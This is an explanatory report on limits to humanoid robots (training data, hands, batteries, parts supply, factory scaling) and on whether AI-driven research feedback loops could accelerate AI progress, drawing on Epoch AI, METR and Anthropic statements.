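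Robots have far less training data than large language models. The roboticist Ken Goldberg calls the difference a "100,000-year data gap", because a person would need that long to read the text used to train the language models. He points out that eight hours of the tedious work of collecting robot data yields only eight hours of data (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*).

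If the person in Goldberg's comparison read day and night, 100,000 years would be 876 million hours, or about 250,000 times the size of the open collection. Recording that many hours at an assumed wage of $20 an hour would cost about $17.5 billion, not counting the robots, and would take 100,000 people more than four years. That is a large undertaking, but not an impossible one for an industry whose humanoid startups raised nearly $12 billion in the first 11 months of 2026. The calculation is very rough, since nobody knows how many hours of handling objects are equivalent to an hour of reading.

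Companies are trying at least five ways to get the data.

| Source | How it works | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | A person controls the robot through the task | The movements suit that robot exactly | Every hour needs a robot and an operator |
| Wearable devices | A person does the task in gloves or an exoskeleton that forces robot-like movements | Detailed data without a robot | Every hour still needs a worker |
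| Human video | People wear cameras while they work | Cheap recordings of real homes and workplaces | Human hands differ from grippers, and video doesn't measure force |
| Simulation | A virtual robot practises | Years of practice in hours | Friction, cloth, food and liquids are hard to model |
| Deployed robots | Robots record their own work for customers | The data pays for itself and grows with sales | The robots must be useful first |

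Teleoperation data most closely matches what the robot will do, but Potter notes that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching and that only a fraction of the recordings may be usable. If only a fifth were usable, the cost and time calculated above would both rise fivefold. The Shanghai company AgiBot collects this kind of data in a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" that includes a mock convenience store.

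Some companies record people at work, which avoids the need for a robot. A startup called Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free, with cameras on the cleaners' caps. Another, Asimov, sometimes offers to pay a worker's entire salary in return for recordings from sensors worn on the job.

Some companies hope to improve simulation with world models, which are in effect interactive videos learned from recordings of real scenes. The models can include messy details that a programmer would leave out, but they do poorly in situations unlike their training data, so someone still has to record the real world.

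Deployed robots could eventually provide far more data than any other real-world source. A fleet of 10,000, each working 20 hours a day, would record 73 million hours a year and reach Goldberg's figure in 12 years. Better robots would sell in larger numbers and collect more data, which would improve the next robots.

Deepak Pathak, Skild's chief executive, calls getting data from customers' use of robots a "chicken-and-egg problem". Robots may need that data before they can do useful work, but customers won't use many robots until they can. The market is still at an early stage. According to a research firm cited by Hindustan Times, more than 60% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research.

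Remote control lets a company sell a robot before it is fully autonomous, with a person taking over whenever it gets stuck. Each intervention also provides a demonstration of something the model couldn't do. Tau Robotics already brings a humanoid to customers' homes and charges $60 an hour for cleaning. Human help adds to the hourly cost, so this approach works best for jobs where the robot needs help only occasionally.

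### A hundred steps in a row

Even a reliable robot can fail at a long job. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any failure ruins the whole task, the chance of finishing is pⁿ. With 100 steps,

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%,  0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%.

Reducing the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 therefore turns usual failure into usual success. At the 52% success rate from the Humanoid Olympics, a robot would complete five chores in a row only about 4% of the time.

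The formula assumes that failures are independent and permanent. In reality, bad lighting might spoil many steps of one attempt and none of the next, which would leave more attempts free of errors than the formula predicts. More importantly, people constantly make small mistakes and correct them. If f is the chance of a mistake at each step and r is the share of mistakes that the robot notices and fixes, the chance of finishing becomes

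(1 − f(1 − r))ⁿ.

A robot that makes a mistake in 1% of steps but fixes 90% of its mistakes would finish a 100-step task about 90% of the time. Learning to recover from mistakes can therefore help as much as making one-tenth as many.

Roberts, in *Beyond Spectacle*, considers recovering from a mistake the hardest part of a complex task, because the robot has to detect that something has gone wrong and then work out what to do. At the Beijing games, a cable at the wrong angle or a package that shifted was enough to cause trouble. Some mistakes, such as dropping an egg, can't be fixed.

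Demonstrations by skilled operators contain few mistakes, so a robot trained only on them learns little about how to recover from a mistake. Trial and error lets the robot make its own mistakes and learn which responses work, but in a home or factory a failed attempt may break something or hurt someone.

Robots also need memory for long jobs. A robot assembling a bed has to remember which screws it has tightened, even when its cameras can no longer see them. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes. According to Understanding AI, it compresses earlier observations into text and can cover up to 15 minutes. That is still short of the hours it can take to assemble a bed or paint a room.

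Théophile Gervet, president of the startup Genesis AI, thinks robotics companies should build skills that last five or ten minutes and leave longer planning to general AI companies. This could work for a job with predictable stages, but people often change a plan because of what they discover while carrying it out. In Second Thoughts, Newman gives examples such as a stuck bolt or a rotten vegetable. The planner would need detailed and timely reports from the model that moves the hands, and that model might not identify which details matter.

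### Evidence that robots could improve quickly

Training on many tasks helps robots learn new ones. In the Humanoid Olympics test, Physical Intelligence also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model that had not been trained on the company's large collection of robot data. That model succeeded at none of the tasks and completed only 9% of the average task, compared with 72% for the company's own robot model. The Toyota Research Institute ran a broader comparison with 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials. A model with general robot training matched or beat single-task models on nearly all the tasks.

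Neither comparison shows how long the gains will continue as the data grows. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that robot models become able to learn from videos of people as the models get larger, which is a more direct sign that scale helps. If this continues, companies could rely more on human video, which is much cheaper than teleoperation.

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general AI model that it hadn't designed to control machines. The following week, an OpenAI robotics employee connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The result after five iterations was astonishingly good, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Astra also briefly led the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of specialised robot models.

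Earlier language models mostly broke a chore into steps and left the movements to other software. Astra specifies where the gripper should go, and conventional software then calculates the joint angles. In one experiment, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave Astra a video of a person doing a new task, and the robot arm completed it on the first attempt. The sock, by contrast, took 176 demonstrations, but a single filmed success is weak evidence of how often the method works.

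*机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports the most informative test. A robot arm controlled by Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The samples are small, but the difference is much too large to be luck. Astra could find the objects and plan the movement in both tasks, but fitting the puzzle piece also required precise contact, the part of manipulation that simulators and cameras handle worst.

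Speed is another limit. Astra pauses for seconds between movements, which is fine for painting but too slow for catching an egg. Direct control of a four-legged robot required 50 commands a second, or one every 20 milliseconds, and a two-second pause is 100 times as long as that. When an experimenter had Astra try it, the robot ran for only five seconds because the model couldn't keep up.

Researchers disagree about what this means for specialised robot models. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thinks one large model could eventually both reason and control movement well. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that Astra will replace them, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too large to run on the robot itself. A large model could instead plan while a small one on the robot handles fast movements. This would avoid the speed problem, but the small model would still have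 to learn to make precise contact.

Astra might also help with the data shortage. One researcher gave it video and movement data from a real robot, and it built a matching simulation in which virtual robots could practise. If general AI models can produce such simulations cheaply, they could reduce the shortage even if they never control a robot directly. The simulations would still have to model friction and soft materials accurately.

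Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, but after the first Olympics he lowered his estimate to at least six. He expects making them reliable and safe to take much of that time. Waymo's self-driving cars were on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024. If household robots also took 15 years to go from the 2025 demonstrations to sale, people could buy a capable one in about 2040.

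## What limits robot bodies and their numbers?

Even with perfect control software, a robot would need a body that could do the work, and replacing human labour would take an enormous number of them. Robot hands can move almost like human hands, but they are far behind on touch and durability. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, while billions of people do physical work.

### Robot hands and human hands

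A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors and about two dozen degrees of freedom, the separate ways its joints can bend or turn. In Second Thoughts, Newman writes that some robot hands match it on individual attributes, and that some have as many as 27 degrees of freedom, but that none comes close to its combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. An Economist article that Hindustan Times reprinted in December 2026, however, says the top robot hands "now match, or surpass, the dexterity of a human hand".

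The two judgements are compatible if The Economist means movement, as it seems to, and Newman means everything a hand has to do. The Economist also cites Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics lab at New York University, as saying that robot hands are less sensitive than human ones. People can easily find a single grain of sand by touch, or notice small differences in temperature between objects they pick up.

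The Economist's claim about movement is well supported, but only for the best robot hands. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) found that leading hands are converging on 20–22 active degrees of freedom, meaning ones the robot can control independently. Manufacturers sometimes quote the total instead, which includes joints that only follow other joints. One widely used hand has 12 in total but only 6 active. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* says most robot hands fall well short of the human hand for this reason.

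Extra joints help a robot hand grip objects, up to a point. Xiaomi analysed 1,827 factory procedures and reported that hands with 17–21 degrees of freedom grasped objects stably 15–38% more often than hands with 6–15, with diminishing returns beyond 23. Xiaomi makes a hand with 21, so it has an interest in this result.

A robot that has the joints can't necessarily use them. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) calls a hand dexterous if it can change an object's position or orientation without putting it down. A gripper with two parallel jaws isn't dexterous by this definition, because it can hold almost any object but can turn very few of them in its grasp. Turning an object is harder with the palm facing down, because the fingers must also keep it from falling.

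A popular checklist of 33 human grasps tests only whether a robot hand can hold objects, and it no longer separates good hands from cheap ones. The DexLink hand weighs 320 grams, costs less than $400 and can do all 33 grasps, according to Pei.

Touch is a bigger gap. *Slowly‐adapting type II afferents contribute to conscious touch sensation in humans* describes four main types of touch-sensitive nerve fibre in the hairless skin of the hand. Some respond to vibration and fine texture, others to edges and steady pressure, and one type also signals grip force and skin stretch. MIDAS, a research robot hand, has 283 touch sensors, about a sixtieth as many as a human hand, and each measures force in three directions. Some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a single robot fingertip, but Newman says none has made them tough enough for heavy use.

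A camera can sometimes replace touch, as when Physical Intelligence's robot spread peanut butter without force sensors. But a robot's fingers often block the camera's view of the point where they touch an object.

### Strength, heat and battery life

Every position for a robot's motors has a drawback. The table shows three common hand designs, based on Pei's survey.

| Design | How it moves the fingers | Main advantages | Main drawbacks |
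|---|---|---|---|
| Direct drive | Each joint has its own small motor and gearbox | Joints move independently and are easier to control | Heat, limited finger strength and the cost of 16–20 motors |
| Linkage | A few motors push rods that move several joints together | Strong, durable and cheap | Harder to turn objects within the hand |
| Tendon | Motors in the forearm pull cables | Light hand with many joints | Cables rub, stretch and slacken, so they need adjustment |

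Many robot hands launched in 2026 combine these designs. Tendons curl the fingers with a lot of force, while linkages or small motors in the palm move them sideways.

A stronger robot needs more powerful motors, which drain the battery faster and produce more heat. An electric motor's turning force is roughly proportional to its current, but the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current, so holding twice the load produces about four times as much heat. Newman reports that a human-sized robot gives off about twice as much heat as a person but lacks the human body's ways of getting rid of it, and that overheating is a serious problem in continuous work.

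Two-legged robots can typically run for only a few hours before recharging. A larger battery helps less than one might expect because the robot has to carry it. If power use is proportional to total weight, then

running time = e × b / (k × (m + b)),

where b is the battery's mass, m is the mass of everything else, e is the energy stored per kilogram of battery and k is the power needed per kilogram of robot. For a 50-kilogram robot, going from a 5-kilogram battery to a 10-kilogram one increases the running time by 83%. Going from 20 to 40 kilograms increases it by only 56%, and the robot then weighs 90 kilograms.

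Newman doesn't expect batteries to be a lasting obstacle, because robots could swap battery packs or run from a cable. Wheels make weight less of a problem, but a wheeled robot can't climb stairs.

### Wear and safety

A robot that can do a task once is much easier to build than one that can do it hundreds of times a day for years, particularly in a dusty factory or a greasy kitchen. Wires eventually break if a joint keeps bending them. The Brooklyn company Reflex wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends, according to Hindustan Times.

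A robot hand that closed once every ten seconds for 20 hours a day would close 7,200 times a day. At that rate:

- The open-source ORCA hand's test of 10,000 cycles without a failure would cover less than a day and a half of work.
- The 300,000 grasps that the maker of the Wuji Hand claims would cover about six weeks.
- Reflex's 20 million bends would cover about seven and a half years, if each grasp bent the wire once.

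The ORCA hand might have lasted much longer, since it was still working when the test ended. Its joints are designed to dislocate before they break, which should make repairs easier. But Pei found little evidence of long-term reliability for robot hands in general. A robot that needed new hands every six weeks would be expensive to run.

Strength also conflicts with safety. A robot that can do heavy labour can probably injure the people near it, and doubling the speed of its arm quadruples the energy of a collision. Stopping can also be dangerous. A self-driving car that malfunctions can usually pull over or brake, but a walking robot that freezes may fall on someone or leave a pan on a lit stove.

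Robots may therefore spread first in homes, where many chores need little strength. Infobae's *Los robots tendrán un impacto económico asombroso* (2026), a Spanish version of an Economist editorial, reports that experts expect the first million humanoids in American homes within 5 to 15 years. However, even a robot with weak motors can hurt a child by falling on one.

Designers can avoid many of these problems by building a robot for one kind of job. Reflex's robot is two metres tall and has pincers for hands and wheels instead of legs. This design works well for some jobs, but a machine gentle enough for a kitchen may be too weak for a building site. Replacing most physical workers would therefore probably take several kinds of robot.

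### What a robot costs

Humanoid robots have become much cheaper. One of the first humanoids in Righetti's lab cost around $1 million in the mid-2000s, and an equivalent machine from a large Chinese manufacturer now costs about $50,000. The average price of a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree fell by 72%, from about $82,600 in 2023 to roughly $23,000 in 2025.

Larger production runs probably explain only part of the fall in Unitree's prices. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* assumes that costs drop by 20% each time production doubles, as they did for solar energy. If production doubled four times in two years, as worldwide humanoid output roughly did, costs would fall by 59%. Some of the rest may come from selling more small, cheap models.

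The assumed rate matters a great deal over longer periods. Todd starts with a $100,000 robot and considers a thousandfold increase in production, or about ten doublings:

100,000 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ $10,700.

Todd also gives a range of 5–40% per doubling for other industries. At 5% the robot would still cost about $60,000, and at 40% it would cost about $600, which is hard to believe for a machine with dozens of motors.

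A humanoid robot that can do useful work may cost much more than the cheapest models on sale. Noetix's Bumi costs less than $1,600, but Daily Maverick quotes the research firm Counterpoint as saying that such products are designed for interaction and mobility, not for work tasks. Good hands add a lot to the price. The Shadow Dexterous Hand costs more than $100,000. A hand with 22 active degrees of freedom is now available for about $6,500, but a pair would still cost more than half the average price of a Unitree robot.

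### How many robots there are, and what they do

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), published by Epoch AI, is the most detailed study of robot production. It estimates output in 2025 and how quickly output had been doubling since 2022.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | About 81,000 | 10 months |
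| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | About 3.5 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | About 2.7 years |

Other counts of humanoids vary widely, partly because definitions differ. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted about 7,000 sold in 2025, excluding consumer and military models, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026). The research firm Omdia counted roughly 13,000, according to Ngo's *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (2026). Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) puts the total from Chinese makers at 14,400, about 80% of the market, which implies some 18,000 worldwide. By any of these counts, humanoids are a tiny share of all robots.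 Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025 and had 5 million in operation, according to IFR's *Press releases* (2026).

A six-month doubling time means production quadruples every year. If this continued until 2031, twelve doublings would turn 16,000 humanoids a year into about 66 million. Denain and Rivière's extrapolation gives 75 million, but they don't trust the trend. Doubling production is much easier from a few hundred robots than from half a million. Most buyers have also wanted humanoids for research or marketing, so their demand is weak evidence of how many employers would buy a robot to do a job.

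Growth in 2026 has been fast but perhaps slightly below that trend. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of the year. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reported another 16,000 in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter matched the third, the year's total would be about 54,000. That would be 3.4 times Denain and Rivière's figure for 2025, or one doubling every seven months.

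Counterpoint classified 13% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 as manufacturing robots and 5% as warehouse or logistics robots, together about 4,000 machines. Another 19% were for service and guidance, and nearly all the rest were for entertainment, data collection or research.

TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026), by contrast, reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments in the same period. The two counts may use different categories. ChinaTalk's *The Robots Are Here*, discussing Unitree's prospectus, reports that commercial customers are a growing share of the company's buyers and that most seem to use the robots for dancing. A paid performance is a commercial use, but it isn't the kind of work that would let machines replace people.

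Most of the third quarter's growth came from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops. AgiBot expected to have about 1,000 robots at Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. Factory and warehouse use was still at the proof-of-concept stage. Carmakers, among the earliest industrial customers, were running trials with single- or double-digit numbers of humanoids in their plants.

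A few robots do useful work for long periods. Kommersant's *IFR* (2026) reports that a robot at the battery maker CATL fits connectors with more than 99% accuracy and has completely replaced manual labour at that step. The company Figure said several of its machines had sorted parcels for about 200 hours without operators stepping in. These jobs are repetitive and happen in controlled places, so they are weak evidence that the same robots could work in a kitchen or on a building site.

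### Building the factories

If employers wanted millions of robots, manufacturers would need new factories before they could increase output much. Denain and Rivière estimate that a factory would take 6–9 months to build in China with unlimited funding, although 10–12 months is more usual. Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Building a factory takes at least two years in most Western countries, but manufacturers can convert an existing American car plant in 6–10 months.

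Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. They base this on RoboFab, Agility's 70,000-square-foot factory, which they assume could make 6,000 humanoids a year. That is below Agility's target of 10,000, but 12 to 40 times RoboFab's present output of about 150–500. This is a large assumption, but at that rate RoboFab would have about the same output per square foot as a car factory.

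They expect the 20 plants to need about 40,000 people to build them and 40,000–120,000 to run them. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, and with the same ratio of workers to robots, the plants would need nearly 790,000. They would probably need fewer, because larger factories should need fewer workers per robot. Most of the jobs don't require advanced skills, and workers could train while the factories were being built.

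### The shortage of reducers

Robots also need parts, and the scarcest at present are high-precision reducers, the gearboxes between motors and joints. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer makes the joint turn more slowly and with more force. For example, a 100:1 reducer turns 3,000 revolutions a minute into 30 and, because of friction, multiplies the turning force by slightly less than 100. This lets a small motor lift a heavy leg.

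The robot in Denain and Rivière's estimate uses six planetary reducers, which carry heavy loads in places such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so the maximum number of humanoids is

3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 or 2,000,000 ÷ 4 = 500,000.

Even this ceiling is generous, because it assumes that robot makers could buy every reducer and leave none for other machines.

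More reducers alone would not be enough. The table shows how many humanoids the current world supply of several parts would allow, and how much that supply would have to grow to build 10 million a year.

| Part | Humanoids a year from current supply | Growth needed for 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 20-fold |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20-fold |
| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and fingers | 1 million | 10-fold |
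| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 8-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 7-fold |
| Servo motors | About 4.5 million | About 2-fold |

Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are not a problem, since the world already makes far more of them than robot makers would need.

More dexterous hands would reduce the number of humanoids that could be built each year. The robot in the estimate needs only about 22 reducers because its hands aren't very dexterous. Denain and Rivière say that Tesla's latest Optimus robot has roughly 50 actuators, or powered moving units, in each hand. But Pei, citing analyses of Tesla's patents, gives 25 for each arm, so 50 may be the total for both hands. If each of those 50 actuators needed a strain wave reducer, every robot would use 62 of them instead of 12, and the current supply of 12 million would be enough for only about 194,000 humanoids a year. If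 Optimus had 50 actuators per hand, the supply would be enough for about 107,000. Existing suppliers may also struggle to make enough reducers small enough for fingers.

Manufacturers can avoid some of this demand, since many jobs in warehouses and light manufacturing don't require full human dexterity. Physical Intelligence, for instance, has done precise tasks with simple grippers. Production of reducers is also likely to rise, because they are much easier to make than computer chips and don't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect production to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand. A fourfold increase would be enough for 2 million humanoids a year. They think a surge could increase production 10–30 times, enough for 5–15 million a year.

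### A surge in demand

Denain and Rivière looked at wars to estimate how quickly manufacturers might respond to such a surge. In the table, a growth factor of 1.25 means production rose by 25% a year.

| Product | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor during | Increase in the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 times |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 times |
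| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 times |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 times |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 times |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 times |

In the cases considered most comparable, the growth factor rose 1.4 to 2.2 times. Quadruped production already doubles every ten months, which is a growth factor of 2.3 a year. The same increase would raise that to between 3.2 and 5.1, or a doubling every five to seven months.

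It is hard to know whether these cases are too optimistic. A government at war can order a car company to make tanks, but it is unlikely to order one to make household robots. But robots that could replace a large share of manual workers would be worth far more than tanks or shells, so investors might spend much more on them.

Denain and Rivière then imagine that demand for robots becomes almost unlimited at the end of 2027. They assume that humanoid production has reached about 200,000 a year by then. Wartime growth rates would raise this to 10–30 million a year by the end of 2030. They consider that too high, because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories and waiting for parts. After allowing for these delays, they give three levels for humanoid production at the end of 2030:

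- 1.5–3 million a year seems "clearly achievable".
- 5–10 million a year is plausible if reducer production expands aggressively and factories open on time.
- More than 15 million a year would require unusually good luck, and probably robots with simple hands.

Market forecasts for 2030 are lower. The market research firm IDC (2026) expects about 510,000 humanoids, while Bank of America expects 1.2 million. These are predictions of sales, whereas Denain and Rivière ask how many robots manufacturers could build if demand were unlimited. Bank of America also predicted 90,000 shipments in 2026, but manufacturers had shipped only about 38,000 by the end of September.

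The surge at the end of 2027 is an assumption rather than a forecast. It would require robots that could do most manual tasks by then, and Holson's estimate of at least six years for home robots suggests this is too early. If the surge came later, production would also reach the projected levels later, although manufacturers would probably start from a larger base.

The estimates also assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the whole expansion. Denain and Rivière leave out superintelligent AI and mostly leave out robots that help build more robots, either of which could speed up the expansion.

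### Robots compared with workers

Denain and Rivière say that "billions of people do physical work" but don't give an exact number. If that number is 2 billion, a year's output of 3 million humanoids would equal 0.15% of the manual workforce, and 10 million would equal 0.5%.

The number of robots needed to replace human workers depends on how fast the robots are and how long they can work. Today's robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, according to Epoch AI, but they could work 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot three times slower than a person would do 83% of what the person does in an eight-hour day, and a robot ten times slower would do 25%. If robots became as fast as people, each could do the work of two and a half people, so 800 million robots could replace 2 billion workers.

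At a steady 10 million a year, building 800 million robots would take 80 years, and the early ones would wear out long before the last were finished. If production instead doubled every year from 10 million in 2031, the total would pass 800 million in 2037, about ten years after the imagined surge in demand. One speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots, so ten years is at the fast end of that estimate. Manufacturers would have to make 640 million robots in 2037 alone, which would take about 1,300 factories the size of Tesla's Texas plant.

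## Could progress accelerate without uploads or robots?

An intelligence explosion might need very few robots, because most AI research happens on computers that already exist, while an industrial explosion would need hundreds of millions. The number needed for an intelligence explosion depends on which part of AI development speeds up.

### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which AI could improve AI. It could develop better software, including training methods and synthetic training data. It could design better chips and better ways of making them. AI and robots together could also build more chips.

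| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Physical work required | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All research at AI companies | Keeping existing data centres running | About 3 months to train a leading model, much less to refine one |
| Chip technology | All research and design at chip companies and their suppliers | Laboratory tests, refitting factories, making the new chips | Months to refit, then many months to make enough chips |
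| Chip production | All labour for building and running chip factories | Mining, transport, construction and factory work | Years to build a factory |

None of the three loops needs uploads, because AI systems do the thinking. Only the chip production loop needs robots by definition. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design, while people in existing factories can install and run the new equipment. The software loop needs the least physical work, and human technicians in data centres already do it.

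Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate the loops in the order the table lists them. Software comes first because AI companies can record their own software work and train AI on it. Chip technology comes next because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at other companies, which leaves AI developers with less to train on, and because hardware experiments take place in the physical world. Chip production comes last because it needs advanced robots.

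### Is better software enough?

Whether software alone could produce an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly the returns to research diminish. If the number of chips stays fixed and AI systems do all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, but the next improvement is usually harder to find.

If each doubling of total research effort yields r doublings of efficiency, each new doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last. With twice as many researchers at work, the time it takes changes by a factor of

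2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate of 1.2, at which each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before. But the estimate's range is 0.4 to 3.6, and at 0.4 each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the one before, so progress slows and the explosion ends.

They estimate about a 50% chance that the software loop alone could sustain acceleration. Adding the chip technology loop raises this to 75%, and adding chip production raises it to 90%. They call these estimates very rough and exclude human obstacles such as regulation and war.

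Nobody has tested the software loop with a fixed number of chips, because AI companies keep buying more. Davidson and colleagues attribute recent progress to a 4.2-fold yearly increase in computing power and a threefold yearly increase in software efficiency. If the computing power stopped growing, software would have to improve 2.3 times as fast just to keep overall progress at its old pace:

(ln 4.2 + ln 3) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.3.

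Some software improvements may also be useful only with more chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite research suggesting that training methods improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models but 2.5-fold for the largest. They illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which A is software efficiency, T is the computing power used for training, and

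capability = min(A, T) × T.

Better software helps here only until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² until somebody adds chips. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to have more computing power every year. If the supply of computing power were fixed, they would have reason to look for different methods.

Davidson and colleagues think even a successful software explosion would be very unlikely to produce superintelligence within hours or days, partly because training a new model takes about three months. They estimate that software efficiency could rise about a trillionfold before it reached physical limits. If the recent relationship between computing and capability held, that gain would equal about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

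### How strong is the software loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists led by a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the loop. They asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of software efficiency on AI capability) > 1.

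They set the first quantity at 1, because software efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling every year. They measured the third using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests. The third quantity's value of 6.5 means that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The second quantity must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

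To estimate the actual productivity gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Claude models released more than a year apart. The newer model scored 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. That is about 9% a point, compounded, since 1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4. At 15% a point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold. They concluded that the loops were "not currently strong enough" but seemed to be getting stronger.

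This conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate that software efficiency, counted across every stage of development, improves tenfold a year. That estimate raises the return to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7% a point, so 9% would pass the test. But the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate. If the true gain was twofold, the top of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey, each point was worth only about 4%, and the loop fails the test with either estimate of software efficiency.

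Newer evidence comes from METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR's overall range was wider, from 1.3 to 3. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

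Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR also warned that its index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

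Anthropic has a safety threshold for the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress, and its own position has moved quickly:

- In July 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers and did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration.
- In September, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.
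- On 9 November, it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain.
- On 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both November statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

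METR was less sure than Anthropic about the July models. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Doubling the speed of research would be a large change, but AI could do that once and then give no further boost. Anthropic's researchers still used their models mainly as assistants in October, and the company's computing power was growing throughout. The evidence therefore shows that AI is speeding up AI research, but not that the acceleration could sustain itself on software alone.

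Researchers interpret the trend differently. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that friction will make progress look more linear than exponential, because adding AI agents to a problem produces more repetition and waste. Two of the economists behind the September paper discussed several such obstacles in a note for METR (2026), but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

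### Amdahl's law

As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human reviewers couldn't keep up and review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, shows how much such a step matters. If a share p of a process becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

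1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose AI makes 80% of a research project a hundred times faster, while the other 20% consists of physical tests that take as long as before. The gain is

1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/100) ≈ 4.8.

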